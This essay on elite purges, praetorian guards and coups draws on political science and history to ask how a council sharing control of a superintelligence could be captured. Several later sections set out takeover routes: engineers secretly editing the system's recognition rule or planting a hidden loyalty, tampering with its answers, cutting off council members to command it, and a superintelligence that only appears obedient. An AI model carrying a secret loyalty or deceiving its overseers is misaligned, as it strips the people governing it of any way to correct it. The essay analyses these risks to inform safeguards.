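A ruler gains most from a purge when his colleagues are most likely to overthrow him, but the purge may provoke them to act. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken control of the country.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers therefore purge when their colleagues are temporarily weak. In the model, a coup would succeed now with probability p₁, or later with probability p₂ if the ruler does nothing. A purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their friends for a while. It reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c), where c measures how severe the purge is. The officers tolerate it as long as their later chance is at least as good as their present one, so the ruler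 can go as far as

c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

If a coup would succeed 20% of the time now and 50% of the time later, c can be as high as 1.5. The later chance of success then falls from 50% to 20%. The officers would have recovered their strength, but the ruler has used their temporary weakness to keep them weak.

To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports and histories to track 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged military officers or security chiefs in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Leaders who took power in a coup faced a lower risk of another coup for roughly their first three years. Sudduth thinks this is because a successful coup shows how many armed people support the new leader. These leaders were also more likely than others to purge for about their first six years, even when Sudduth left out purges of people connected to the previous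 government. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power on 17 July 1968 with the help of two officers from outside his party, and he removed both by the end of the month.

Sudduth also compared each country with itself and found that purges were more likely when the risk of a coup was below that country's usual level. This finding is less direct than a count, because the risk is a statistical estimate and the researcher had to judge from news reports whether a dismissal was political.

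Sudduth and Svolik disagree about secrecy. In Svolik's account, a ruler's allies are slow to act because they cannot tell what he is doing. Sudduth replies that most purges are public, often deliberately. In July 1979 Saddam Hussein, who had just pushed al-Bakr aside, had the names of supposed plotters read out in front of their colleagues. Both are probably right, but about different stages. A ruler can gain control of the guards quietly, and by the time he removes a rival in public it is too late to resist. On a council, a member could secretly change the servant's recognition rule, but the others would notice if a colleague were removed.

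Research also conflicts on whether purges make rulers safer. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) argues that leaders who survive a coup attempt stay in power longer if they purge their rivals, and longer still if the purge is severe. But a leader strong enough to carry out a severe purge might have lasted longer anyway. Across dictatorships generally, purges are associated with more coups and elected legislatures with fewer. Purges may provoke coups, or something else may cause both.

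Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. Baturo and Olar warn that studies can lump purges together with routine reshuffles and overlook milder dismissals because they are harder to observe. A study of generals a ruler sacked after a failed plot also covers a different situation from a study of all ministers who lost their jobs.

Purges within a government can affect its risk of war with other countries. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and a colleague. That left only two of the seven people the Communist Party had named to its top military body in 2022. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) uses the announcement to introduce the point that a leader who fires top generals may be removing obstacles to war or may be damaging his own army. A superintelligence that could replace the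 generals would prevent most of the damage to the army. The purge would still remove people who might have argued against a war, so a shrinking council in command of a superintelligence could be more dangerous to neighbouring countries than a shrinking general staff is today.

### Who loses a seat, and what happens next

Goldring and Matthews followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta, between 1922 and 2020. Dictators purged 91 of them, or 16%. They purged 46 of the 145 members who had been there when the regime began, or 32%, but only 45 of the 427 who joined later, or 11%.

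Founders are harder for a ruler to control. They negotiated their positions when he still needed their support, filled their departments with their own followers, and know each other from the struggle that brought them to power. People who join later usually owe their places to the ruler. The nine original co-principals would be founders, and anyone a faction added to pack the council would be a later member. If the pattern held, these newcomers would be less likely to be purged than the co-principals who appointed them.

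Founders and later members also met different fates after a purge:

| Worst punishment within three years | Founders | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removal | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 45 |

Goldring and Matthews think dictators imprison founders because the other choices are riskier. A founder who stays free can plot. President Agostinho Neto of Angola expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo in the 1970s but released him. Alves then organised a coup attempt in which his men killed seven leading figures. A founder in exile can still campaign, as Trotsky did. Killing founders frightens the ones who remain. President Francisco Macías of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. In 1979 his nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would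 be next, so he overthrew Macías and had him shot.

The three-year limit makes founders look safer than they were. Stalin had Zinoviev shot in 1936, ten years after Zinoviev lost his place on the Politburo, and Bukharin shot in 1938, nine years after Bukharin lost his. Both deaths came too late to be counted as executions in the table. The 16 bodies are also not a random sample, although the result about founders holds when Goldring and Matthews leave out any one of them.

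Goldring and Matthews find little sign that dictators purge founders especially early, whereas Sudduth finds that leaders who seized power in a coup purge most in their first years. The two results are compatible because Sudduth studied military and security officials under many rulers, while Goldring and Matthews studied members of a few top committees, most of them civilians from long-lived parties. The timing of a purge on the council is therefore very uncertain, and the original members would have no reason to relax after a few years without one.

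### The Central Committee elected in 1934

The Soviet Communist Party's 1934 congress elected 139 full and candidate members to its Central Committee. Khrushchev (1956) told a later congress, in *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*, that the police had arrested and shot 98 of them, or 70%, mostly in 1937 and 1938. TIME's *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin* quotes his figure of 1,108 arrests (56%) among the 1,966 delegates who had elected them.

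Khrushchev was not a neutral witness. Meduza's *70 years ago, Khrushchev broke the USSR's silence on Stalinism* (2026) points out that he ran the party in Moscow during the terror, publicly called for more arrests and then led the purge in Ukraine. He had a strong interest in blaming Stalin alone, but much less reason to exaggerate how many of his own colleagues had died.

The committee helped destroy itself by voting to expel its own members. Party rules required a two-thirds vote for each expulsion, and Stalin got these votes at meetings and by circulating ballots. By mid-1937, members could see that people who had voted for earlier expulsions were now among the victims. Under the coalition model, those who expected to be next should have refused to vote for any more.

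Refusing was dangerous, however, because somebody had to go first. Grigory Kaminsky, the health commissar, criticised the police at a committee meeting in June 1937, and they arrested him the same day. In the model, refusing carries no risk, but in Moscow a member who refused risked immediate arrest, while one who voted yes might survive a little longer. Each member had a reason to vote yes, even though most would have been safer if all had voted no. A secret ballot could have helped, but only if Stalin had been willing to accept the result.

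Sudduth thinks large violent purges are rare because the ruler must first have complete control of the police. By 1937, Stalin had been general secretary for 15 years and had defeated his main rivals one after another. A member of the ruling group who captured a superintelligence that ran the police would have that control at once. His colleagues would have no such series of defeats to warn them and no police officers to try to win over.

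He would not necessarily use the control as Stalin did. Stalin killed many people who posed no threat to him, partly because he could not tell who did. A superintelligence could probably identify the threats for the new ruler, which might spare harmless colleagues and make it much harder for a dangerous one to hide. It would do little to protect the harmless if the ruler wanted to frighten people, because killing innocent people would serve that purpose too.

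### Whether the winner kills the loser

Egorov and Sonin's *The Killing Game* (2015) models how power changes hands in dictatorships. The winner of a power struggle can execute the loser or spare him. Killing him gives the winner a quieter period in office, because a spared loser may try again. But if the winner loses a later struggle, the new ruler will be afraid to let a known killer live.

In an invented example, if the winner spares his rival, he has a 60% chance of eventually losing power, and if he loses it, a 10% chance that his successor kills him. His overall risk of being killed is 6%. If he kills his rival, his chance of losing power falls to 40%, but the chance that his successor then kills him rises to 90%, so the overall risk is 36%. Killing the rival makes him 20 percentage points more likely to keep power but 30 points more likely to be killed, so it makes sense for him only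 if he values power more than one and a half times as much as his own life.

Soviet leaders treated defeated rivals more leniently after Beria's execution, which fits this reasoning. In 1957 Khrushchev defeated Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich, who had tried to remove him, and gave them minor jobs far from Moscow. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. Reluctance to return to Stalin's methods probably also mattered, so the case does not show that calculation alone led the winners to spare their rivals.

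Sole command of a superintelligence would weaken the winner's fear of revenge. Suppose it cuts his chance of losing power to 2% if he spares his rival and 1% if he kills him, while his chance of being killed after losing power stays at 10% if he spared the rival and 90% if he killed him. Killing the rival then adds one percentage point to his chance of keeping power and 0.7 points to his risk of a violent death, which rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. He no longer has to value power above his life for the killing to be worthwhile.

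But the winner also gains very little by killing the loser. If he is reluctant to kill a former colleague, or thinks the man might be useful, that could easily outweigh a one-point improvement. The loser's safety would depend much more on the winner's character than it does when both sides expect the struggle to continue. Before the capture is complete, while the winner is still unsure he can keep command, he has more to gain from killing a rival and more to fear from being known as a killer.

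A winner also has more reason to kill a loser who can still claim command. Egorov and Sonin find that winners have a much stronger motive to kill where power is hereditary, because rebels can rally around a deposed king or his heir. A co-principal whom the superintelligence recognises by name is in a similar position. If the winner can delete that name from every copy of the system, the loser becomes an ordinary citizen with a grievance, but he remains a threat for as long as he lives if an old copy might still obey him.

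## Guards and operators who can choose the ruler

A faction that has won its votes and removed its opponents still depends on the people who guard the council chamber and keep the superintelligence running. Rulers have often lost power to such people. The classic praetorian force is small, armed, close to the ruler, hard to replace, and used to being paid for its loyalty. It can kill a ruler in an afternoon, but it seldom governs because it cannot collect taxes or command distant provinces. Instead, it looks for a new ruler who will pay.

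### The Praetorian Guard and the janissaries

The emperor Augustus kept nine cohorts of guards, at first about 500 men each, and stationed only three of them in Rome. In AD 23 their commander, Sejanus, gathered all nine in one camp at the edge of the city. The nearest legions were hundreds of kilometres away.

In January AD 41, officers of the guard killed the emperor Caligula, who had mocked one of them for his squeaky voice. The Senate met to restore the republic. Other guardsmen, who were looting the palace, found Caligula's uncle Claudius behind a curtain, took him to their camp and proclaimed him emperor. A republic would not have needed an imperial guard. Claudius gave each man a bonus worth about five years' pay, and the Senate accepted him as emperor.

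Later emperors had to pay too. In 68 the guard deserted Nero for Galba after one of its commanders promised each man 7,500 denarii. Galba refused to pay, saying that he recruited soldiers and did not buy them. His rival Otho needed to bribe only 23 guardsmen to start the revolt that killed Galba.

Pertinax paid the guard in 193, though less than it wanted, and also tried to discipline it. Guardsmen killed him after less than three months. Two senators then bid for the guard's support. One bid up to 20,000 sesterces a man, and Didius Julianus won with 25,000, according to Coin World's *Year of Five Emperors*. The historian Barthold Niebuhr could not believe that the two had bid against each other. A biographical entry on Perseids, a website for classical texts, defends the story because it closely follows the *Roman History* (1927 translation) of Cassius Dio, who was a senator in Rome at the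 time.

Julianus failed to pay what he had promised and lasted 66 days. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the army of the Danube, and the guard deserted Julianus. Severus tricked the guardsmen into leaving their camp unarmed, surrounded them and dismissed them all. According to Cassius Dio, he executed those who had taken part in killing Pertinax. He then filled a new guard with men from his own legions. In 217 the commander of that new guard had Severus's son murdered and took the throne himself, which very few guard commanders managed.

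The closest case to a council came in 238, after the Senate chose two joint emperors, Pupienus and Balbinus, who distrusted each other. When the guard attacked the palace, Pupienus wanted to call in a separate force of German bodyguards. Balbinus refused because he suspected that the Germans would be used against him, and the guardsmen killed both emperors. Constantine abolished the guard in 312, after beating it in battle.

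The Ottoman sultans tried to solve the problem through recruitment. They took boys from Christian families, made them slaves and trained them as an infantry corps, the janissaries, who would have no relatives at court to favour. By the seventeenth century many janissaries had married, gone into trade and enrolled their sons in the corps. The corps also received a bonus when a new sultan took the throne, which gave its members a reason to want new sultans. In 1622 they overthrew and killed Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them. In 1807 they overthrew Selim III, who had built a second army modelled on European armies.

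But the janissaries never put one of their own on the throne. Every sultan came from the same dynasty, and Mahmud II exploited this during a janissary revolt in 1808 by having his brother killed. He was then the only surviving man of the dynasty, so the rebels had nobody to replace him with. He spent almost 18 years winning over the artillery and the religious scholars. When the janissaries revolted again in June 1826, his artillery shelled their barracks and killed thousands of them, and he abolished the corps.

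Severus, Constantine and Mahmud all needed another armed force to get rid of their guards. Mahmud also survived because his guards had no alternative to him. Operators who disliked one member of a council of nine could offer to serve any of the other eight.

### When a strong guard stays loyal

In a well-known 1996 account, the American political scientist Peter Feaver argued that people create an army because they fear others, and then have reason to fear the army. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. In its simple form, a worse outside threat forces a ruler to build a stronger guard, which makes a coup more likely.

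McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who overthrows a ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model a loyal general receives a share b of the benefits of rule, while one who seizes power gets all of them. Let q be the chance that a coup succeeds, s the chance that the general's army then defeats the outside enemy, and c the cost of the attempt. Loyalty is worth b × s and a coup is worth q × s − c, so the general stays loyal as long as

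s(q − b) ≤ c.

Suppose a coup would succeed 80% of the time, a loyal general gets 0.4 of the benefits, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1. If the army has an 80% chance of beating the enemy, he can expect 0.32 from loyalty and 0.54 from a coup, so he rebels. If the enemy is so strong that the army has only a 20% chance, he can expect 0.08 from loyalty and 0.06 from a coup, so he stays loyal. With these figures, he stays loyal whenever the army's chance is 25% or lower.

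A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can give the general the largest army with which he will stay loyal. In the model, such a ruler never suffers a coup, though he may have to leave the army too weak for the war. A coup becomes possible when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the enemy, he builds a large army, and the general, who knows that the enemy is weak, can turn it on him. If the ruler underestimates the enemy, the army stays loyal but may lose the war.

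McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should always hire the most capable general and control him by limiting his resources. This contradicts the common view that dictators do better with mediocre loyalists. Their conclusion depends on the ruler being able to hand out resources in small amounts, which is easier with tanks than with access to a computer system.

McMahon and Slantchev cite research that found fewer coups in countries at war or in an international crisis, which is some evidence that outside threats discourage coups. But in March 2012 soldiers overthrew Mali's president during a rebellion, and the rebels took the main towns of the north within about ten days. Either the soldiers misjudged the rebels or a dangerous enemy isn't always enough to keep an army loyal.

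A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear a competent army less because the army might stage a coup than because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. Julianus lost his throne in much this way when the guards who had sold it to him declined to fight for him.

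### Setting one guard to watch another

Many rulers build a second force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, to keep the army in check. This is called counterbalancing. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes her book on the practice, for which she compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She included cases where counterbalancing failed. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so they could not show whether the second force had saved them.

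She finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), finds that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate several forces. A presidential guard that expects the army to disband it after a coup, for example, will fight to prevent one.

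Counterbalancing the army with other armed forces does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's control, and army officers who resented it overthrew him in February 1966. Some of the increase could occur because rulers who already sense a plot are more likely to create a new force.

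Counterbalancing also raises the risk that a coup attempt will lead to civil war, though this does not happen often, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. A coup that nobody resists is over in hours, but the soldiers who make a coup fail may also keep the fighting going. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, and cautions that her book does not cover rulers who seize extra power themselves.

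Rulers can also share power with their guards. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. After years of war together, each side believes the other's promises. A council could give its chief engineer a seat, but they would have no such history to make the bargain believable.

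Samuel Huntington thought the character of the soldiers mattered less than the society around them. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he described a praetorian society as one without accepted institutions for settling disputes, so each group uses whatever means it has. The rich bribe, students riot, workers strike and soldiers stage coups. On this view, a ruler who replaces a disloyal guard with a better one will have the same trouble again, as Severus's family did. An engineer with a grievance could take it to a court if the nine members and their staff all accepted its ruling on who was in command, but otherwise he would be tempted to use his access to the servant.

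### Who would guard a shared superintelligence

At least at first, the council would have to work through several groups to use the machine. Few of them would carry weapons, but each could stop something the council needed.

| Group | What it could withhold | What it could do for a faction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Repairs, updates and honest explanations of faults | Change the recognition rule or train in a secret loyalty |
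| Security staff | Entry to the building and protection for members | Lock out some members and admit others |
| Data-centre operators | Power, cooling and network connections | Shut the servant down, or cut off everyone outside the faction |
| Auditors | Confirmation that the servant still follows its official rules | Approve a tampered system, or reject a sound one to force a shutdown |

Staff at an AI company have already helped to choose its leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of the directors who had dismissed him agreed to go, and he returned within five days. The employees threatened to withhold only their future work, and they could do this openly because they were hard to replace and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire them all.

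Security staff, data-centre operators and auditors would be like the Praetorians, able to ruin one commander but in need of another. The main limit on the Praetorians' power was that a guardsman who killed an emperor still could not run the empire. Engineers might escape this limit, because an engineer who secretly put his own name in the recognition rule would command a superintelligence that could run an empire for him. The council therefore has more to fear from a few people who can edit the rule than from a large number who can switch off the power.

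The engineers would also know more than the council, which is the dangerous condition in McMahon and Slantchev's model. They might tell the nine members that a foreign government was about to steal the servant and that they needed emergency access to prevent the theft. The members could ask the servant whether this was true, but the engineers would be best placed to tamper with its answer.

### The bomb in Algiers and Moscow

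Nuclear weapons are probably the closest precedent for a prize that a few custodians hold for distant political leaders. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects case studies of nuclear-armed governments in political turmoil.

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed independence for Algeria revolted, and by morning they held Algiers. At Reggan, deep in the Sahara, a team was preparing a nuclear test for 1 May. President Charles de Gaulle ordered the team to carry it out sooner. General Maurice Challe, who led the revolt, telephoned the test commander, Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry knew Challe well and gave a vague answer. The general in charge of the Sahara sided with Challe and ordered the base to obey him. According to some accounts, Thiry spent about a day unsure which side to take.

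Thiry's team exploded the bomb at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The revolt had collapsed about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. An engineer had driven the bomb's core to the test tower in his small Citroën while the armed convoy travelled empty. The yield was about 0.7 kilotons instead of the planned 15, partly because of sandstorms that would normally have postponed the test.

Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on Algeria, doubts that the device was ever in real danger. The rebels did not try to seize it and could not have used it as a weapon, because it was built to go off in a test tower. He thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. Even so, two sets of generals and a president gave conflicting orders about a nuclear bomb, and the outcome depended a good deal on one custodian.

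In Moscow, the custodians plotted against the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, they cut the telephone lines to his holiday home in Crimea, and for about 73 hours he could not use the portable console that linked him to the Soviet nuclear forces. Nikolai Sokov, in his chapter of the same book, explains that the system had to work even if an enemy killed the president. When the president's console stopped working, those of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff gained extra powers. The plot therefore needed only those two men and the head of the KGB, which controlled the president's bodyguards and telephones.

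It is unclear what the plotters could have done with this power, because much about the system is still secret. Tertrais writes that the heads of the strategic forces decided to cut the plotters off from it. Sokov thinks the plotters could have bypassed those commanders, and reports that crews at an air base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft on the first morning of the coup. He does not know whether the plotters could have ordered a launch without a warning of attack.

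Afterwards the government took the bodyguards away from the KGB, and Boris Yeltsin later put communications under a separate agency. This counterbalancing did not last long as a safeguard. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his own security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, took the nuclear console. Korzhakov reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

A shared servant would need some fallback too, since members fall ill and lose their connections. Suppose it has nine members, and the rule allows a majority of those who can be reached to give orders. An order takes five votes when all nine can be reached, but only three if somebody cuts off four members. A faction of three with an ally on the communications staff could then command the servant by the proper procedure for a weekend, and might use that time to change the recognition rule permanently. A fixed requirement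 of five votes would prevent this, but cutting off any five members would then leave nobody able to give an order.

The months after the Soviet Union broke up offer a precedent for co-principals. Nuclear weapons remained in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the four leaders agreed to confer before anyone used them, but Yeltsin could order a launch without telling the other three. Ukraine looked for a technical way to block launches from its territory, and Russian experts estimated that Ukraine could take over operational control in nine months. Officers in charge of some of the missiles and bombers there swore allegiance to Ukraine. Feaver notes that Russia had formal authority over such officers, while Ukraine was the government able to pay them. The four governments settled the matter without fighting, with a lot of help from the United States, and the last weapons left for Russia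 in 1996.

These cases are mildly reassuring about custodians, most of whom acted cautiously. But a stolen bomb can only threaten and destroy, whereas a superintelligence could find the rebels' enemies, pay their soldiers and govern the country. An engineer in Thiry's position would therefore be much more tempted, and a faction would have far more to offer him.

### When machines replace the guards

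Automation could eventually replace most of these guards and operators. A superintelligence could maintain its own software, and robots could look after the buildings. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also warns that a ruler who took power with human help could then replace his helpers, including the most loyal.

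Automation would probably replace the operators gradually, and the last few left would be very powerful. Julianus had to promise money to thousands of guardsmen, but a faction that needed only three engineers could offer each of them a share of the world. The engineers would also know they had little time left to sell their help. Janissaries rebelled when sultans began to build the armies that would replace them, and De Bruin finds more coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force. A council that announced it would fully automate the superintelligence's operations next year would give its operators a similar reason to act before then.

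Once no human operators remained, the superintelligence would guard itself. An obedient one would be a better guard than any the Romans had, because bonuses, bribes and insults would not sway it. It could refuse any change to the recognition rule that lacked the required votes, no matter who entered it. But if a faction had captured it before the last engineer left, nobody outside that faction could correct it.

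A superintelligence that only appeared obedient would be much more dangerous than the Praetorians. Severus could dismiss the guard because he had brought legions from the Danube, and Mahmud could destroy the Janissaries because he had artillery. A council that had handed its weapons, power stations and communications to a single superintelligence would have no stronger force to use against it.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup. The suppliers would have to build their systems separately, because copies of one system would share any secret loyalty. Two separately built superintelligences could check each other, and each could resist an attempt to capture the other. If De Bruin's findings carry over to machines, such an attempt would be less likely to succeed but more likely to turn into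 a war between two superintelligences that control weapons.

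## What decides a struggle at the top

The guards and engineers around a shared superintelligence would have the same problem as soldiers during a coup. When two people claim to be in command, everyone below them wants to be on the winning side but may not know which side will win. The council's vote settles the struggle if most of them wait for it and obey the winner, but if they have already chosen a side, it only confirms their choice.

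### Soldiers who join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh argues that a military coup is closest to a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He contrasts this with the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, in which soldiers back the cause they prefer. Soldiers seldom want to fight their own army, and those who join the losing side may be killed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the ground also find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding.

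Suppose an officer values staying loyal to the government at 2 and ending up on the losing side at −20. If the plotters have a chance p of winning, the expected value to him is −20(1 − p) if he joins them and 2 − 20p if he stays loyal. He changes sides once he thinks their chance of winning is above 55%. If he valued loyalty at 10, he would hold out until 75%, and at 20 he would never change sides.

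Ten officers with weak loyalties might therefore all stay or all defect, with no difference in their opinions, depending on what they expect each other to do. Plotters try to make each officer expect the others to defect, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, and this can become true if officers defect because they believe it.

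Singh's main example is Ghana, which had about ten coups and coup attempts (Anderson 2016). In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men captured the radio station in Accra, announced that he had taken over and nearly brought down the government. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had far more force but gave up within three days. Their front man's hands shook at a televised press conference, and that evening state television showed Boris Yeltsin on a tank, denouncing them.

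Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. Senior officers succeeded more often than junior ones, and plotters who looked in control usually won. Both findings fit his theory, since a general can summon other generals and tell them the matter is settled. They also fit the view that a coup is a battle, because generals command more troops and the side that is winning can more easily look in control.

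The theory has a limit. The presidential guards De Bruin describes fight to save their own unit, so they may resist even when the plotters look strong, just as the officer who values loyalty at 20 may.

Voters can behave like Singh's soldiers. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh, begins with an essay by the satirist C. Northcote Parkinson on how to sway a parliament. Parkinson's undecided members, some of them deaf or drunk, vote with whoever is around them. Members of a nine-person council would presumably pay more attention, but one who expects five colleagues to back the likely winner can't stop him by voting no, and may suffer for it later.

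### Prestige, secrets and the choice of voters

Communist parties had elaborate rules about who could remove a leader. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) uses newly available documents and memoirs to examine how much those rules mattered after Stalin and Mao died. Torigian finds that one account of these struggles fits much better than another. In the better account, rivals rely on personal prestige and damaging secrets, they fight over which body gets to decide, and the army and police choose whose orders to obey. In the other, a leader wins by offering the best policies or rewards to a fixed group of voters, and the army and police simply carry out the result.

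Policy differences explain little about these struggles. Khrushchev helped arrest Beria in June 1953. That same month, he wrote a memorandum about Latvia that resembled Beria's proposals for Ukraine and Lithuania. Beria's colleagues feared his police, and the files it might hold on them, more than his policies.

Prestige could matter more than formal office. In 1977 Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, held the top posts in China's party, government and army. On 1 August that year, at a celebration of the army's anniversary, the crowd rose to applaud a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping, who had been back at work for less than a month. The party leadership issued a notice condemning the incident, and staff officers mocked the notice. The generals remembered Deng from the civil war, and by 1981 he had pushed Hua aside.

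Torigian had to rely partly on memoirs by people with reasons to flatter themselves, and some of the memoirs contradict each other. He also chose periods just after a dominant ruler's death, when nobody's authority was secure. The political scientist Victor Shih has argued for systematic data over close reading of memoirs, an approach Torigian criticises. Shih still calls *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* a major contribution in his review.

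### Three removals and the lesson of 1957

On 26 June 1953 Beria went to a meeting of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, while army officers hid nearby. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had just proposed removing Beria from his posts when Malenkov, rattled, pressed a secret button to call the officers in before anyone had voted. But Khrushchev told an adviser that he raised his own hand first and the others followed. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who helped arrest Beria, thought some of the members believed he was staging a military coup.

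Two tank divisions took up positions in Moscow. The following week the Central Committee, which alone had the right to expel Beria, approved his removal without letting him speak. Molotov later said that Khrushchev had frightened everyone by claiming that Beria was preparing a coup. Molotov called the claim foolishness but admitted that they had believed it.

Four years later, seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium wanted to remove Khrushchev, who later called them the "anti-party group". Zhukov, by then defence minister, told them that the army would not support his removal, and demanded a meeting of the full Central Committee. Army planes brought the committee's members to Moscow. When the head of the KGB and another marshal walked in on the Presidium with a group of these members, one of Khrushchev's opponents said that tanks would follow the officers the next day.

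At the Central Committee's meeting, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving 38,679 executions under Stalin. Khrushchev had taken part in the terror too, but a former secret policeman said the head of the KGB had destroyed the papers that would have compromised Khrushchev.

Anastas Mikoyan, who supported Khrushchev, thought the outcome had depended on how the Central Committee heard of the dispute. He wrote that the committee would have approved Khrushchev's removal if the Presidium had presented it as already decided. Historians still disagree about who deserves credit for the rescue. *She Saved Him* (2025) argues that Yekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership, did much to start it.

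The men who arrested China's Gang of Four in 1976 had this case in mind. The Gang, made up of Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three allies, held four of the thirteen Politburo votes in Beijing. Their opponents had at least six and probably more. When one opponent favoured settling the matter at a meeting, a colleague asked whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. The Gang could appeal a Politburo defeat to the Central Committee, where its opponents were not sure of a majority.

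So on 6 October, four weeks after Mao's death, the palace guard arrested all four. Their allies in Shanghai had an armed militia, and some of them wanted to fight. They gave up after about a week, when one of their leaders pointed out that the militia could not resist the army.

| Episode | The vote | The force behind it | What happened to the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beria, 1953 | Accounts differ on whether the Presidium voted; the Central Committee approved afterwards | Army officers and two tank divisions | The winners shot Beria and six associates |
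| "Anti-party group", 1957 | The Central Committee overruled a majority of the Presidium | The army and the KGB | Lesser posts, then expulsion of the leading members from the party |
| Khrushchev, 1964 | The Presidium and the Central Committee both removed him | The KGB | A pension |
| Gang of Four, 1976 | None before the arrest; the Politburo approved that night and the Central Committee nine months later | The palace guard, with the army in reserve | Long prison terms, including two suspended death sentences |

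### Why armed men still wanted a vote

The winners had force on their side in all four cases, but they still went to some trouble to hold votes. In 1957 Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents. Mikhail Suslov, another of Khrushchev's supporters, asked what crime anyone could accuse them of, and Khrushchev let the Central Committee decide. The losers defended themselves for a week, though the audience often shouted them down, and they all survived.

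Torigian accepts that rules matter to the extent that rivals avoid breaking them more openly than they need to, and losers would rather accept defeat than split the party. He also finds that generals and police chiefs do not overthrow a united civilian leadership.

Khrushchev's own removal came closest to the official procedure. In October 1964 his colleagues called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea and criticised him in the Presidium for two days, until he agreed to retire. The Central Committee then voted him out without a debate. He reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody could have told Stalin to go, and took some credit for the change.

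However, the head of the KGB had met Khrushchev's plane and replaced his guards, so Khrushchev had little chance of appealing to the Central Committee as he had in 1957. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev was still very powerful, and that his deputies moved against him because they feared he was about to replace them.

Singh's theory helps to explain why people with guns would want a vote. An officer who hears the result knows that the other officers have heard it too, so he can guess whom they will obey. Hua's rank had a similar effect in 1976. Marshal Ye Jianying, who supported the arrests, told Hua that they had been relatively easy because Hua had made the decision as the party's first vice chairman and head of government. If Ye had acted alone, other generals might have wondered whose orders counted. But a vote or a title can reassure officers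 even when the process is unfair to the loser, as it was to Beria, who never got a hearing.

These cases don't show that procedure saves lives. The losers of 1957 and 1964 survived after being defeated at formal meetings, but the Gang of Four also survived, and the guards arrested them without a meeting. Whatever the procedure, winners had a reason to spare their rivals if they feared that a later ruler would treat them as they had treated those rivals.

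### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, but they lost the struggle that followed, even though neither side had soldiers.

OpenAI's board had started the year with nine members. Three left and nobody replaced them, so four votes became a majority. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without warning or a formal meeting. The four who acted were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

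Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has added detail about their reasons. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

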